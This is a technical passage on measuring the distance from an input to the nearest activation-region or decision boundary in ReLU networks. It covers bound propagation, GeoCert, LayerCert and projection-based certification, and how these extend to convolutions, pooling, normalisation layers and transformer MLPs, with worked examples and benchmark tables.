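Linear bound propagation still computes the gradient table, during backward substitution. For the network with 784 inputs and four layers of 300 neurons, one run takes about 293 million multiplications, or about twice that in programs that store the lower and upper coefficients separately. The layer-by-layer recursion takes 212 million. Bisection with 24 runs takes at least 7 billion, or 33 times as many as the recursion. An interval pass can reduce this number by leaving fewer neurons to bound.

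The main reason to use it is that maintained software already handles many architectures. The Python library auto_LiRPA derives bounds for general PyTorch computations. The user sets the norm and the radius, then calls compute_bounds with the method "backward", as the auto_LiRPA quick-start guide shows. This call returns bounds on the network's outputs, so the simplest way to bound the pre-activations is to pass the library a version of the network that outputs all of them.

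The same library underlies α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 neural network verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its developers recommend the main version over the competition version, which is only for reproducing the competition results. MATLAB has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, but the functions listed on MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* page test whether the class can change, not how close the nearest activation-region boundary is.

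Luna accepts only boxes as input sets, so it can find l_∞ distances but not l_2 distances. Boxes make pixel limits easy to include, since clipping an l_∞ ball to those limits gives another box. On the 2025 competition's benchmarks, LeCates and Wu found Luna's bounds comparable to or tighter than auto_LiRPA's, with a lower overall running time. They also note that Luna's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to floating-point rounding.

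Plain CROWN is the right setting for computing the boundary distance. α-CROWN takes more computation to optimise the slopes of the lower lines for unstable neurons, which doesn't help here because no neurons are unstable at or below the boundary distance. CROWN-IBP takes less computation, but it uses interval bounds for the intermediate layers, so it can classify a neuron as unstable at a radius where it is still stable and give a radius below the true distance.

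The extra computation is useful on larger balls, where some neurons switch. At (0.5, 1.05) in the example network, neuron 4's l_2 ratio is 0.247, but the neuron switches on at a distance of 0.237. CROWN, with slope 0 for neuron 3's lower line, certifies that neuron 4 stays off up to a radius of about 0.20, a safe bound that the gradient table at the input can't provide.

### Local density measures

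Another group of methods measures how dense the region boundaries are near the data. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every neuron's bias and compute the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume in a tiny ball around an input (for a two-dimensional input, boundary length per unit of area). The average over the data is the network's local complexity.

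They show that the density at x is approximately the expected value, over the noise, of the sum of

‖g_j‖_2 φ_σ(z_j(x))

over all neurons that can still affect the output, where φ_σ is the normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A neuron contributes most when its pre-activation is close to zero and its gradient is large. The sum needs every neuron's gradient norm, so this formula doesn't avoid the expensive part of the exact calculation either.

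A density can't certify that a ball around an input is free of boundaries, because it adds up contributions from many neurons while the boundary distance depends on the nearest one. For example, with σ = 0.1 and gradients of length 1, an input on a single hyperplane has a density of 4.0, and an input at a distance of 0.1 from ten hyperplanes has a density of 24. The second input has six times the density, even though it has a boundary-free ball of radius 0.1 around it and the first has none.

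The density also depends on how the weights are scaled. At (1, 0.5) in the example network, with σ = 0.1 and the unperturbed pre-activations, neuron 4 contributes 1.71 to the density and neuron 5 contributes 0.48. The earlier rescaling of neuron 5 by a factor of 10 leaves the function and the regions unchanged, but it puts the neuron's pre-activation ten standard deviations from zero. Neuron 5's contribution then nearly vanishes, and the density falls by 22%. Comparing densities between networks with differently scaled weights can therefore mislead.

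Local complexity is more useful for tracking one network during training. Patel and Montúfar trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images and found that local complexity dropped late in training, while robustness to adversarial changes rose.

However, a function can have more boundaries without being less smooth. Gamba and colleagues counted the regions along lines through the inputs of residual networks of increasing width. The number of regions kept growing with width, but beyond a certain size the networks' outputs deviated less and less from a straight line. Many neighbouring regions in the wider networks probably have nearly the same affine function, so crossing a boundary there may change the gradient very little.

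## GeoCert and other methods that follow the ball across boundaries

Even where the boundary distance is a valid lower bound on pointwise robustness, it can be much smaller than the robustness itself. At (1, 0.5) in the example network, the boundary distance is 0.0632, but the class doesn't change until a distance of 0.25.

A program can raise the bound by crossing the nearest facet, computing the gradients in the next region, and continuing until it reaches the decision boundary. The methods below all do this, but they differ in how they measure the distance to a region's facets and in how many regions they must search.

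### One region and its nearest neighbours

Suppose a classifier gives each class s a score f_s, and class c has the highest score at x. Every score is affine in the region of x, so the inputs there at which c ties with another class s lie on a hyperplane. The distance to this decision hyperplane has the same form as a neuron's ratio:

(f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_s‖_q.

Croce and colleagues test whether the smallest of these distances is at most the boundary distance. If so, that smallest distance is the exact pointwise robustness. The test takes almost no extra computation once a program has the gradients of all neurons.

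It rarely succeeds on ordinary networks. For fully connected networks trained in the usual way on handwritten digits, clothing images and traffic signs, it gave the exact answer for 0.02% to 1.12% of test images. For convolutional networks, it gave practically no exact answers. On networks trained to have more distant boundaries, its success ranged from almost none of the digits to almost all of the traffic signs.

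Where the test succeeds, it can also show how good an attack is. For one of these specially trained traffic-sign networks, the test succeeded on 12,596 of 12,630 images. For 2,330 of those, the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small perturbations that change the class, returned a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary. The largest was 235% longer. An attack that does well on average can therefore still greatly overstate the robustness of an individual input.

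When the test fails, Croce and colleagues continue into neighbouring regions:

1. Sort the neuron hyperplanes by distance. The nearest one gives a lower bound on the robustness. If the decision boundary passes through the region, its nearest point there gives an upper bound.
2. Cross the nearest hyperplane by changing that neuron's state in the gating pattern, and recompute all the hyperplanes.
3. Reduce the upper bound if the decision boundary is closer in the new region, and add the new hyperplanes to the list.
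4. If the upper bound is below the distance of the next hyperplane, it is the exact answer. Otherwise, that distance is the new lower bound, and the program crosses the next hyperplane.

In the example, the first region gives a lower bound of 0.0632 and an upper bound of 0.2506. Crossing neuron 4's hyperplane reduces the upper bound to 0.25. The next hyperplane, neuron 1's, is 0.354 away, so 0.25 is the exact distance.

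This description leaves out several special cases, and the published version checks at most five neighbouring regions. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, checking the neighbours raised the mean l_2 bound from 0.22 to 0.29. A convex relaxation by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter gave 0.69 for the same network. The gap was smaller for a ten-layer network trained on clothing images, where checking the neighbours raised the bound from 0.56 to 0.64 and the relaxation gave 0.68.

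A convex relaxation bounds the scores on a whole ball at once, however many regions the ball contains. Searching five extra regions doesn't extend a ball far when a thousand hyperplanes surround the input.

### How GeoCert finds the nearest decision boundary

GeoCert removes the limit on the number of regions and uses exact distances to facets instead of distances to hyperplanes. Jordan and colleagues represent the inputs that share x's class as a union of convex pieces and look for the largest ball around x that fits inside this union.

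For an arbitrary union of polyhedra, even listing the sides can be infeasible. Jordan and colleagues construct k slabs in n dimensions, each with two sides, whose union has a boundary with on the order of k^(n−1) convex pieces. The regions of a ReLU network avoid this problem because they form a polyhedral complex, meaning any two regions that touch meet in a complete face of both. Each facet therefore has at most one region on either side, and the boundary of the union consists of whole facets. The number of these facets is at most the total number of inequalities defining the regions.

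The proof adds neurons one at a time. A first-layer neuron cuts every existing region along the same hyperplane, so the new pieces fit together. A deeper neuron can cut neighbouring regions along different hyperplanes, but its pre-activation is continuous, so both cuts meet the shared face at the same points. In the example, neuron 4's switching line changes direction at (0.7, 1.2) without leaving a gap. Class scores are continuous too, so cutting the regions along the decision boundary also produces a polyhedral complex.

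GeoCert searches this complex outwards from x:

1. Find the facets of the region that contains x, including any decision facets, which are the pieces of the decision boundary inside the region. Compute the distance to each by linear or quadratic programming and put them all in a priority queue, a list that always returns its nearest member first.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it is a decision facet, stop. Its distance is the pointwise robustness.
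4. Otherwise, open the region on the other side unless the program has already done so. Compute its gradients, add its facets to the queue and return to step 2.

The first decision facet to leave the queue is the nearest one to x. Let r be its distance from x, and let y be any input with a different class. The line segment from x to y must either leave the opened regions or cross the decision boundary inside them. Either way, it passes through a facet that is still in the queue or has just left it, and every such facet is at least r from x. So y is also at least r from x.

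By the same argument, the distance to each facet that leaves the queue is a lower bound on the robustness, so a user who stops the program early still has a certificate.

To open a region, the program normally changes one neuron's state. If two neurons share a hyperplane, it has to change both, because changing only one gives a gating pattern whose inequalities hold only on the hyperplane.

### The search in the example network

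The zero line of the local score, 3x1 + 1.2x2 − 3.35, is 0.0774 from (1, 0.5). Neuron 4's hyperplane is closer, so the one-region test fails.

GeoCert opens two regions. The table gives the l_2 distance from (1, 0.5) to each facet.

| Facet | First region (neuron 4 on) | Second region (neuron 4 off) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | none | 0.354 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.0 | none |
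| Neuron 4 | 0.0632 | shared with the first region |
| Neuron 5 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| Decision boundary | 0.2506 | 0.25 |

In the first region, the local zero line is a real decision facet only from (1.117, 0) to (1.017, 0.25), and this segment is much farther from the input than the line's nearest point. GeoCert first removes neuron 4's facet from the queue, which certifies a radius of 0.0632. It then opens the second region, where the score is 0.2x2 − 0.05. The decision facet there lies on x2 = 0.25, and its nearest point is (1, 0.25). GeoCert removes this facet next, so the pointwise robustness is 0.25.

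Neuron 1's inequality is redundant in the first region but forms a facet of the second. A program that finds a neuron redundant in one region therefore can't drop it from the rest of the search.

The search also works with other stopping conditions. To find how far the affine formula remains valid, it can stop at the first facet that changes the output's gradient. In the earlier example at (0.4, 1.1), where neuron 3's switch leaves the score unchanged, the search would cross neuron 3's facet and stop at neuron 2's, 0.141 from the starting point.

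### Opening fewer regions

With distance as the priority, GeoCert has to open every region that meets the interior of the final ball. Many of these may lie in directions where the classifier is very confident, so the decision boundary can't be near. Jordan and colleagues use this by ordering the facets by a potential instead of by distance:

φ(y) = ‖y − x‖_p + the smallest value of g_s(y) / L_s over the other classes s,

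where g_s = f_c − f_s is the lead over class s and L_s is an upper bound on how fast this lead can change. The second term is a distance that any path from y still has to cover before the class can change.

The search remains correct because φ never decreases along a ray from x. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the first term and can lower the lead by at most L_s, which subtracts at most 1 from the second term. On a decision facet the smallest lead is zero, so φ equals the ordinary distance, and the first decision facet to leave the queue is still the nearest.

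Suppose that a facet is 0.2 away and that c leads by at least 1 everywhere on it. If L = 5, the facet's potential is at least 0.4. If the decision boundary is 0.3 away, GeoCert finishes without opening the region behind that facet.

The potential also gives a better starting bound. In the example, the steepest gradient in the two regions has length √10.44, so L can be 3.23. The potential at the input is then 0.25/3.23 = 0.0774, so GeoCert can certify this radius before crossing any facet. The extrapolated distance was wrong as an estimate of robustness, but it is a valid lower bound here because no nearby gradient is steeper.

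For networks trained on all ten MNIST digits, the potential reduced the average number of opened regions from 90.3 to 27.5 with 40 hidden neurons and from 17.1 to 9.7 with 70. With ten classes, each facet requires one program per competing class because the smallest lead isn't convex. Jordan and colleagues partly avoid this extra computation by computing one potential for a whole region rather than for each facet.

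An upper bound U on the robustness reduces the work within each region. The distance from x to any input with another class is such a bound. Jordan and colleagues run a gradient-based attack from many random points near x, then bisect the line between each successful result and x. U falls again whenever a closer decision facet enters the queue. In the example, the first region's decision facet gives U = 0.2506, which rules out neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 because their ratios are at least 0.354.

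These ratios apply to only one region, so the program has to repeat the comparison in each new region. But if linear bound propagation proves that a neuron is stable on the whole ball of radius U, that neuron can't form a facet anywhere in the ball, and the program can ignore it throughout the search.

### Worst-case cost and early benchmarks

None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case. Computing pointwise robustness is NP-complete in l_∞, and Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the l_1 distance to within a factor of about ln n is NP-hard, where n is the number of neurons. GeoCert's running time is roughly the number of regions it opens times the time needed to solve the programs for one region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

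The networks in the original experiments were far from this worst case. One, trained to distinguish ones from sevens, had 70 hidden neurons, which allow 2^70 gating patterns, but GeoCert opened only about five regions per image on average. These networks were small, and their training penalised large weights. Ordinary networks probably have far more regions around each image. The l_2 robustness in the table below is about 1.6, more than 2,000 times the median boundary distance in Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network. The networks differ, but a ball that much wider could meet a very large number of regions.

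In 2019 Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU's state with a 0-1 variable and uses a general solver to search over the patterns. The table gives averages over 128 images of ones and sevens. Fast-Lip is a quick lower bound based on Lipschitz constants.

| Hidden neurons | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact distance | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
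|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l_∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
| 40 | l_∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 70 | l_2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40 | l_2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

Mixed-integer programming was faster than GeoCert in all four cases. GeoCert took longer on the smaller network than on the 70-neuron one, so the number of neurons alone doesn't predict its running time well. The 70-neuron network has only ten neurons in its first layer, which may keep the number of regions low.

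GeoCert's advantage is that it gives a useful bound before it finishes. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer program finished within the limit of five minutes per image, and GeoCert had the larger l_2 lower bound on every image. For one image, GeoCert's bound was 2.251 and the mixed-integer program's was 2.0. However, the mixed-integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a bound between 2 and 4 even if it could have proved one. On another image, five minutes of computation raised GeoCert's bound only slightly, from the Fast-Lip starting value of 1.319 to 1.356.

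### LayerCert searches layer by layer

GeoCert solves many similar optimization problems. For example, when it crosses the facet of a last-layer neuron, it computes the distances to the first-layer neurons' facets again in the new region, even though the first-layer hyperplanes haven't moved. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) presents the LayerCert algorithm, which avoids this repetition by using the nested structure of the regions.

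The first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space into large regions. The second layer divides each of these into smaller ones, and so on. LayerCert keeps regions from all levels in one priority queue. When a region leaves the queue, the program does two things:

- It computes the distances to the neighbouring regions at the same level that lie inside the same larger region, and adds these neighbours to the queue.
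- If there are more layers, it adds the smaller region at the next level that contains the nearest point to x, with the same distance. If there are none, the gating pattern is complete, and the program looks for a decision boundary instead.

In the example, GeoCert without pruning solves nine programs for neuron facets, five in the first region and four in the second. LayerCert solves six: three for the first layer, two for neurons 4 and 5 in the first region, and one for neuron 5 in the second. The first-layer programs are also smaller because they include only the three first-layer inequalities. LayerCert does not search the next first-layer region because it is 0.354 away, farther than the decision boundary at 0.25.

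Lim and colleagues prove that LayerCert never solves more programs than GeoCert if both methods order regions by distance and run to completion, and no region is at exactly the same distance as the decision boundary. They match each LayerCert program with its own GeoCert program, which has at least the same constraints.

The hierarchy also lets LayerCert discard many regions at once. If interval arithmetic shows that the class can't change within a first-layer region, the search skips all the smaller regions inside it. To shorten the search further, LayerCert uses CROWN to find an affine function that is never larger than the lead of class c. The class can change only in the half-space where this function is zero or negative, so the search can begin at the point in that half-space nearest to x.

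The next table gives averages over 100 images of ones and sevens, using the l_∞ norm and a maximum radius of 0.3. Both methods used the same open-source solvers on one processor core.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert | LayerCert | LayerCert with both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 neurons | 488 programs, 22.9 s | 228 programs, 8.6 s | 117 programs, 5.8 s |
| 3 of 20 neurons | 3,298 programs, 212 s | 1,618 programs, 62.5 s | 613 programs, 22.6 s |
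| 5 of 20 neurons | 82 programs, 9.5 s | 44 programs, 3.4 s | 30 programs, 2.1 s |

On the network with three layers of 50 neurons, LayerCert solved an average of 3,132 programs, against GeoCert's 1,567. This doesn't contradict LayerCert's theorem, because all the methods ran out of time on some images, and a faster method solves more programs before the limit. LayerCert was still faster, but a typical speedup of three to ten times doesn't change which networks these methods can handle.

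Xu and colleagues also search layer by layer, but they visit neighbouring regions in order of steps from the start instead of distance. To find the nearest class change, they keep a box around x whose half-width is the smallest class-changing perturbation found so far, and shrink the box whenever they find a smaller perturbation. If T hyperplanes pass through the box, the search may have to check up to 2^T patterns. Because the search doesn't proceed by distance, stopping early gives no lower bound. Its advantage is that the same traversal can also find the range of the output on a box or check that the output always rises with a particular input.

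### Projections instead of programs

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, avoid linear and quadratic programs altogether. Their algorithm decides whether the class can change within a fixed radius ε, and it measures distances only to hyperplanes, which the ratio formula gives directly. Starting with the region of x, it processes each region as follows:

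1. If a decision hyperplane is within ε, find its nearest point to x and run the network on that point. If the class there differs from the class of x, or the point lies exactly on the decision boundary, answer "not robust". If the class is the same, answer "unknown".
2. For every neuron hyperplane within ε, add the gating pattern with that neuron's state changed to a queue, unless the program has already seen this pattern.
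3. Take the next pattern from the queue. If there are none left, answer "robust".

A hyperplane is never farther away than the facet it contains, so the search can't miss a region that reaches into the ball, but it may also process regions that contain no inputs. At a radius of 0.4 in the example, neuron 1's hyperplane is close enough for the search to add the pattern in which only neuron 1 has changed, if it gets that far. No input has this pattern, because x1 − x2 would have to be both above 1.3 and below 1. Processing an empty region takes time but can't produce a false "robust" result.

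The basic algorithm sometimes has to return "unknown" because a decision hyperplane also extends beyond its region. For a radius of 0.2, the first region's decision hyperplane is inside the ball, 0.0774 from the input, but the hyperplane's nearest point has the same class as the input. The hyperplane might still contain a real decision facet elsewhere in the ball, so the algorithm returns "unknown". The correct result is "robust", because the real facet is 0.2506 away. Fromherz and colleagues suggest using a quadratic program as a fallback, which would settle this case.

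A variant records the ambiguous hyperplane and continues through the rest of the queue. At a radius of 0.2, it finds nothing else and still returns "unknown". At 0.3, it opens the second region, finds the class change at (1, 0.25) and correctly returns "not robust". On four MNIST networks with 100 test images each, this variant reduced the number of "unknown" results from 40 to 15.

A second variant processes hyperplanes in order of distance and returns the largest radius it can certify. It stops at the first decision hyperplane it reaches, whether or not the class changes there. In the example it returns 0.0774, which is larger than the boundary distance but less than a third of the true robustness.

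The speed-up in the experiments was large. The table gives median times for deciding l_2 robustness at a radius of 0.25 on those four MNIST networks, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The projection results are for the variant that searches the full queue.

| Hidden layers | Projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons | 0.012 s (1 timeout, 4 unknown) | 10.99 s (9 timeouts) | 97.02 s (33 timeouts) |
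| 6 of 20 neurons | 0.174 s (7 timeouts, 5 unknown) | 78.93 s (42 timeouts) | over 120 s (100 timeouts) |
| 9 of 20 neurons | 7.389 s (37 timeouts, 3 unknown) | over 120 s (80 timeouts) | over 120 s (100 timeouts) |
| 3 of 40 neurons | 6.712 s (37 timeouts, 3 unknown) | over 120 s (73 timeouts) | over 120 s (100 timeouts) |

Part of the difference comes from running projections in batches on a graphics processor, but most of it probably comes from replacing an optimisation problem with a dot product. GeoCert is also faster than mixed-integer programming here, although it was slower in its own benchmark. That benchmark computed the full l_2 distance, about 1.6, whereas this one stops at 0.25, and a search that spreads outwards from the input benefits most from a small radius. The networks and their training also differed.

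Even with projections, the running time grows with the number of regions. Widening the three layers from 20 to 40 neurons each raised the median time by a factor of more than 500, and the method timed out on over a third of the images. It handled much larger networks only when training had pushed the neuron hyperplanes away from the data. On one such network, with 20 layers of 100 neurons, the median time was 0.057 seconds.

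The projection method finds fewer class changes in l_∞. At a radius of 0.01 on the smallest network, GeoCert found that 5 of the 100 images were not robust, while the projection method identified none of them and returned "unknown" for 6 images. In l_∞, a hyperplane often has more than one nearest point, and the algorithm tries only one, which may lie outside the region even if another lies inside it.

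### Complete verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Given enough time, a complete verifier always decides correctly whether a property such as robustness holds. The leading ones no longer go through regions in order of distance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won that year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues ranked Vibecheck second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. GeoCert, LayerCert and Fast Geometric Projections did not enter in either year.

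α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It first bounds the scores on the whole ball. If the bounds don't settle the question, it picks an unstable neuron, treats the cases "on" and "off" separately and computes tighter bounds for each. A branch fixes the states of only a few neurons, so one successful bound can rule out a class change in a huge number of regions at once, whereas GeoCert would have to open each region separately. The worst case is still exponential.

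These tools return yes or no for a fixed set of inputs, usually a box, which corresponds to an l_∞ ball. Finding the pointwise robustness therefore takes a series of runs with different radii. Halving the search interval ten times reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 1,000, but the last runs are likely to be the slowest because their radii are close to the true distance.

Rounding also matters most at these radii. The 2026 competition rules required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. A tool still received full points if the network's computed output missed the required condition by no more than 10^−4, but the organisers did not use such a counterexample to penalise a tool that had reported the opposite result. Ladner and colleagues note that counterexamples extremely close to the boundary can be valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the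 network runs. The last digits of a robustness radius found by bisection may therefore depend on the software that evaluates the network.

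## Convolutions, pooling, normalisation and transformers

The exact formula requires only that every pre-activation be an affine function of the input once we fix the gating pattern. Many layers besides the dense ones in the example network meet this condition, but the main parts of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, don't.

| Layer | Is the formula exact? | What the program must do |
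|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling | yes | nothing new |
| Residual connection | yes | add the gradients of both paths |
| Leaky ReLU | yes | replace each 0 in the gates with the small slope |
| Batch normalisation at inference | yes | use the pre-activation after normalisation |
| Max-pooling over N inputs | yes | add N − 1 inequalities per unit |
| GELU, SiLU | no | – |
| Attention, RMSNorm, LayerNorm | not in the token embeddings | use the vector that enters one MLP |

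### Layers that keep the formula exact

A convolution is affine, and each filter at each image position counts as one neuron. Because the positions share weights, a first-layer filter has the same gradient norm everywhere, except where it overhangs the edge of the image. The residual network that Lee and colleagues trained has 1.44 million first-layer neurons, but they need only 64 norms, one per filter. Using the same norms at the edges is safe, because it can only make a ratio smaller. Deeper convolutions still need the full gradient calculation.

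A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so their gradients add too. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) notes that max(0, z) + z = max(z, 2z). A residual connection around a ReLU changes its slopes from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, but the neuron still switches at z = 0.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of 0.1 in the example network, neuron 3 passes on −0.2 at (1, 0.5). Neuron 4 then has pre-activation 0.4 and gradient (3.1, 0.8), and the l_2 boundary distance rises from 0.063 to 0.125. Lee and colleagues used leaky ReLUs in their recurrent network for speaker identification. A recurrent network applies the same neurons at every time step, and each application counts separately, so their 512 neurons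 produce up to 14,848 ratios for a 29-step sequence.

*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers piecewise linear activations that change slope at several values. A neuron with such an activation has one hyperplane for each value τ, at distance |z − τ| / ‖g‖_q from the input. For example, ReLU6 caps its output at 6, so its slope changes at 0 and 6, and the distance to the nearer hyperplane is min(|z|, |z − 6|) / ‖g‖_q.

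At inference, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean μ and variance v estimated during training:

ẑ = γ(z − μ)/√(v + κ) + β,

where γ and β are learned constants and κ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This is affine, so one can fold it into the layer's weights, but the neuron now switches at ẑ = 0 instead of z = 0. Suppose neuron 4 had a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0. Then ẑ = 2(z4 − 0.1) = 0.2 with gradient (6, 2), and the distance is 0.032. A program that read z4 before the normalisation would report 0.063, twice the true value.

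The program must also run the network in evaluation mode. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current mini-batch, so the boundaries around one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Qi and colleagues show that for a fixed batch, a ReLU's hyperplane lies |β/γ| standard deviations from the batch mean, measured in the layer's input space along the neuron's weight vector. The neuron's original bias has no effect. Since β starts at zero, every hyperplane initially passes through the batch mean. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) prove in *Batch Normalization Explained* that subtracting the mean minimises the average squared distance between the batch and the layer's hyperplanes. This probably helps explain why Zhang and Wu found narrower regions in networks with batch normalisation.

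### Max-pooling

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its N inputs z_1, …, z_N. The gating pattern has to record which input is largest. If it is input i, the region must satisfy

z_i(x) − z_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j ≠ i,

which is N − 1 inequalities. Lee and colleagues derive them for a single unit and note that they are linear in x, so the region is still a convex polyhedron. Each inequality adds one ratio to the minimum:

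(z_i − z_j) / ‖g_i − g_j‖_q.

The denominator is the norm of g_i - g_j, which can't be computed from the norms of g_i and g_j alone. A program that discards each gradient after computing its norm has to compute the differences before discarding the gradients.

Suppose a max-pooling unit takes the first two pre-activations of the example network as inputs. At (1, 0.5), z2 = 1 is larger than z1 = 0.5. Their gradients differ by (0, −2), so the maximum switches from z2 to z1 at the line x2 = 0.75, which is 0.5/2 = 0.25 away. This line is closer than either neuron's own hyperplane.

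Many networks apply ReLUs just before max pooling. Because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, the largest ReLU output equals the ReLU of the largest pre-activation, and the program can treat the pooling as if it came first. For a pooling unit with N inputs, if the largest pre-activation z_i is positive, the program needs N inequalities, which are z_i > 0 and the N − 1 comparisons between z_i and the other pre-activations. If all the inputs are off, it needs z_j ≤ 0 for each input j. Treating the ReLUs separately would take 2N − 1 inequalities and could report a smaller distance, because it would also count sign changes in smaller pre-activations that don't affect the pooled output.

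Jordan and colleagues state that their results for GeoCert also hold with max-pooling, but max-pooling can add many inequalities. The standard 18-layer residual network max-pools over 3 × 3 windows after its first convolution. For 299 × 299 images, this gives 360,000 pooling units and almost 2.9 million comparisons, twice the number of neurons in the convolution. Lee and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layer with average pooling. In general, they recommend average pooling or convolutions with larger strides, since these add no constraints and usually perform about as well.

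### Smooth activations

GELU and SiLU are smooth alternatives to the ReLU. SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope rises gradually, from 0.07 at z = −1 to 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.93 at z = 1. A network that uses either function is not exactly affine on any ball, and its gradient does not jump where z crosses 0.

One can still compute |z| / ‖g‖_q for such a network, but it measures the distance to the middle of a gradual transition. At z = 0.1, SiLU's slope is 0.55, far from the 1 it approaches for large z. Balestriero and colleagues describe SiLU as a ReLU whose region membership is probabilistic. This is a reasonable way to interpret the sign of z, but the network still has no region boundary.

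Another approach is to replace the activation with a piecewise linear one. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) uses ReLU approximations to turn the curved boundaries of language models into flat pieces. Any distance computed this way is to a boundary of the approximating network, and it depends on how fine the approximation is. If the slope of the approximate activation changes at intervals of width h, a pre-activation within the range of those changes is at most h/2 from the nearest one. The distance therefore approaches zero as the approximation becomes more accurate.

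### Attention bends the boundaries

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, its embedding. The transformer's layers alternate between attention, which mixes information across tokens, and an MLP, a network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. Attention outputs weighted averages of vectors computed from the tokens, and the weights depend on products of the embeddings. The pre-activations after an attention layer are therefore not affine in the embeddings, even if every MLP uses ReLUs, so the surfaces on which neurons switch are curved.

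The ratio |z| / ‖∇z‖_q is then only a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the gradient stays constant until the neuron switches. Take two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, x = 2 and 0, and let the queries, keys and values of an attention head be the embeddings themselves. The head's output for the first token is x·e^(x²)/(e^(x²) + 1). A neuron that subtracts 1 from this output has pre-activation 0.964 and derivative 1.123, so its ratio is 0.858. If only x changes, the neuron switches off at x = 1.224, a distance of 0.776. The ratio overestimates the distance to the boundary, so it isn't a certified radius.

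Holding the attention weights fixed makes the pre-activations affine again, but it changes the network. For the original network, linear bound propagation can certify a radius by enclosing the curved operations between linear bounds. The method is exact for ReLU networks but not with these enclosures, so the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

### The exact distance inside one MLP

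The formula is exact again if we measure distance in the vector h that enters a single ReLU MLP. Let u_j be the row of the input weight matrix that belongs to neuron j, and b_j its bias. The distance is

min over j of |u_j·h + b_j| / ‖u_j‖_q.

The MLP has only one hidden layer, so the gradient of each neuron's pre-activation is its row of the weight matrix. A program can compute the row norms once and reuse them for every token, so finding the distance takes little extra computation after a forward pass. If the vectors of all tokens may change at once, the distance is the smallest of the per-token distances, because each pre-activation depends on only one token's vector.

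This ball certifies only that one MLP stays affine in its own input.

### RMSNorm without a bias

Many language models apply RMSNorm just before the MLP. Let r be the residual vector, the running sum of layer outputs for one token. RMSNorm divides r by its root mean square,

ρ(r) = √((r_1² + … + r_d²)/d),

and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the root.) Let w be the neuron's weight row with each entry multiplied by the corresponding gain. Without a bias, the pre-activation is

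z = w·r / ρ(r).

Since ρ(r) is positive, z has the same sign as w·r. The neuron therefore switches exactly on the flat hyperplane w·r = 0, although z itself is not affine in r. The exact distance in the residual vector is

|w·r| / ‖w‖_q.

For r = (3, 4) and w = (1, −0.5), w·r = 1 and the l_2 distance is 1/√1.25 = 0.894. Dividing the normalised pre-activation z by the length of its gradient, computed by automatic differentiation, overestimates this distance. Here ρ = 3.536, z = 0.283 and the gradient has length 0.311, which gives 0.909.

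In l_2, the ratio never underestimates the distance. Scaling r up or down doesn't change z, so the gradient of z has no component along r. The gradient's length is ‖w_⊥‖/ρ, where w_⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to r. The ratio is therefore |w·r| / ‖w_⊥‖, which is at least the exact distance |w·r| / ‖w‖ because ‖w_⊥‖ can't exceed ‖w‖. If φ is the angle between r and the hyperplane, the exact distance is ‖r‖ sin φ and the ratio is ‖r‖ tan φ. The error is small for a very close hyperplane and grows without limit as r approaches a right angle to it. In other norms, the ratio can be too high or too low. In the same example, the l_∞ ratio is 0.649 and the exact distance is 0.667.

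Balestriero and colleagues observe that the regions of an MLP without biases are cones with their tip at the origin, so dividing a vector by its length never moves it to another region, but it does change the distance to the nearest boundary. In the example with all gains equal to 1, the distance is 0.894 in r but 0.253 in the normalised vector. Doubling r doubles the first distance and leaves the second unchanged.

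With a fixed gating pattern, the MLP's gradient is also constant with respect to h but not r. No neuron switches within the ball around r, but the MLP's output there is a linear function of r divided by ρ(r), so its gradient with respect to r still varies.

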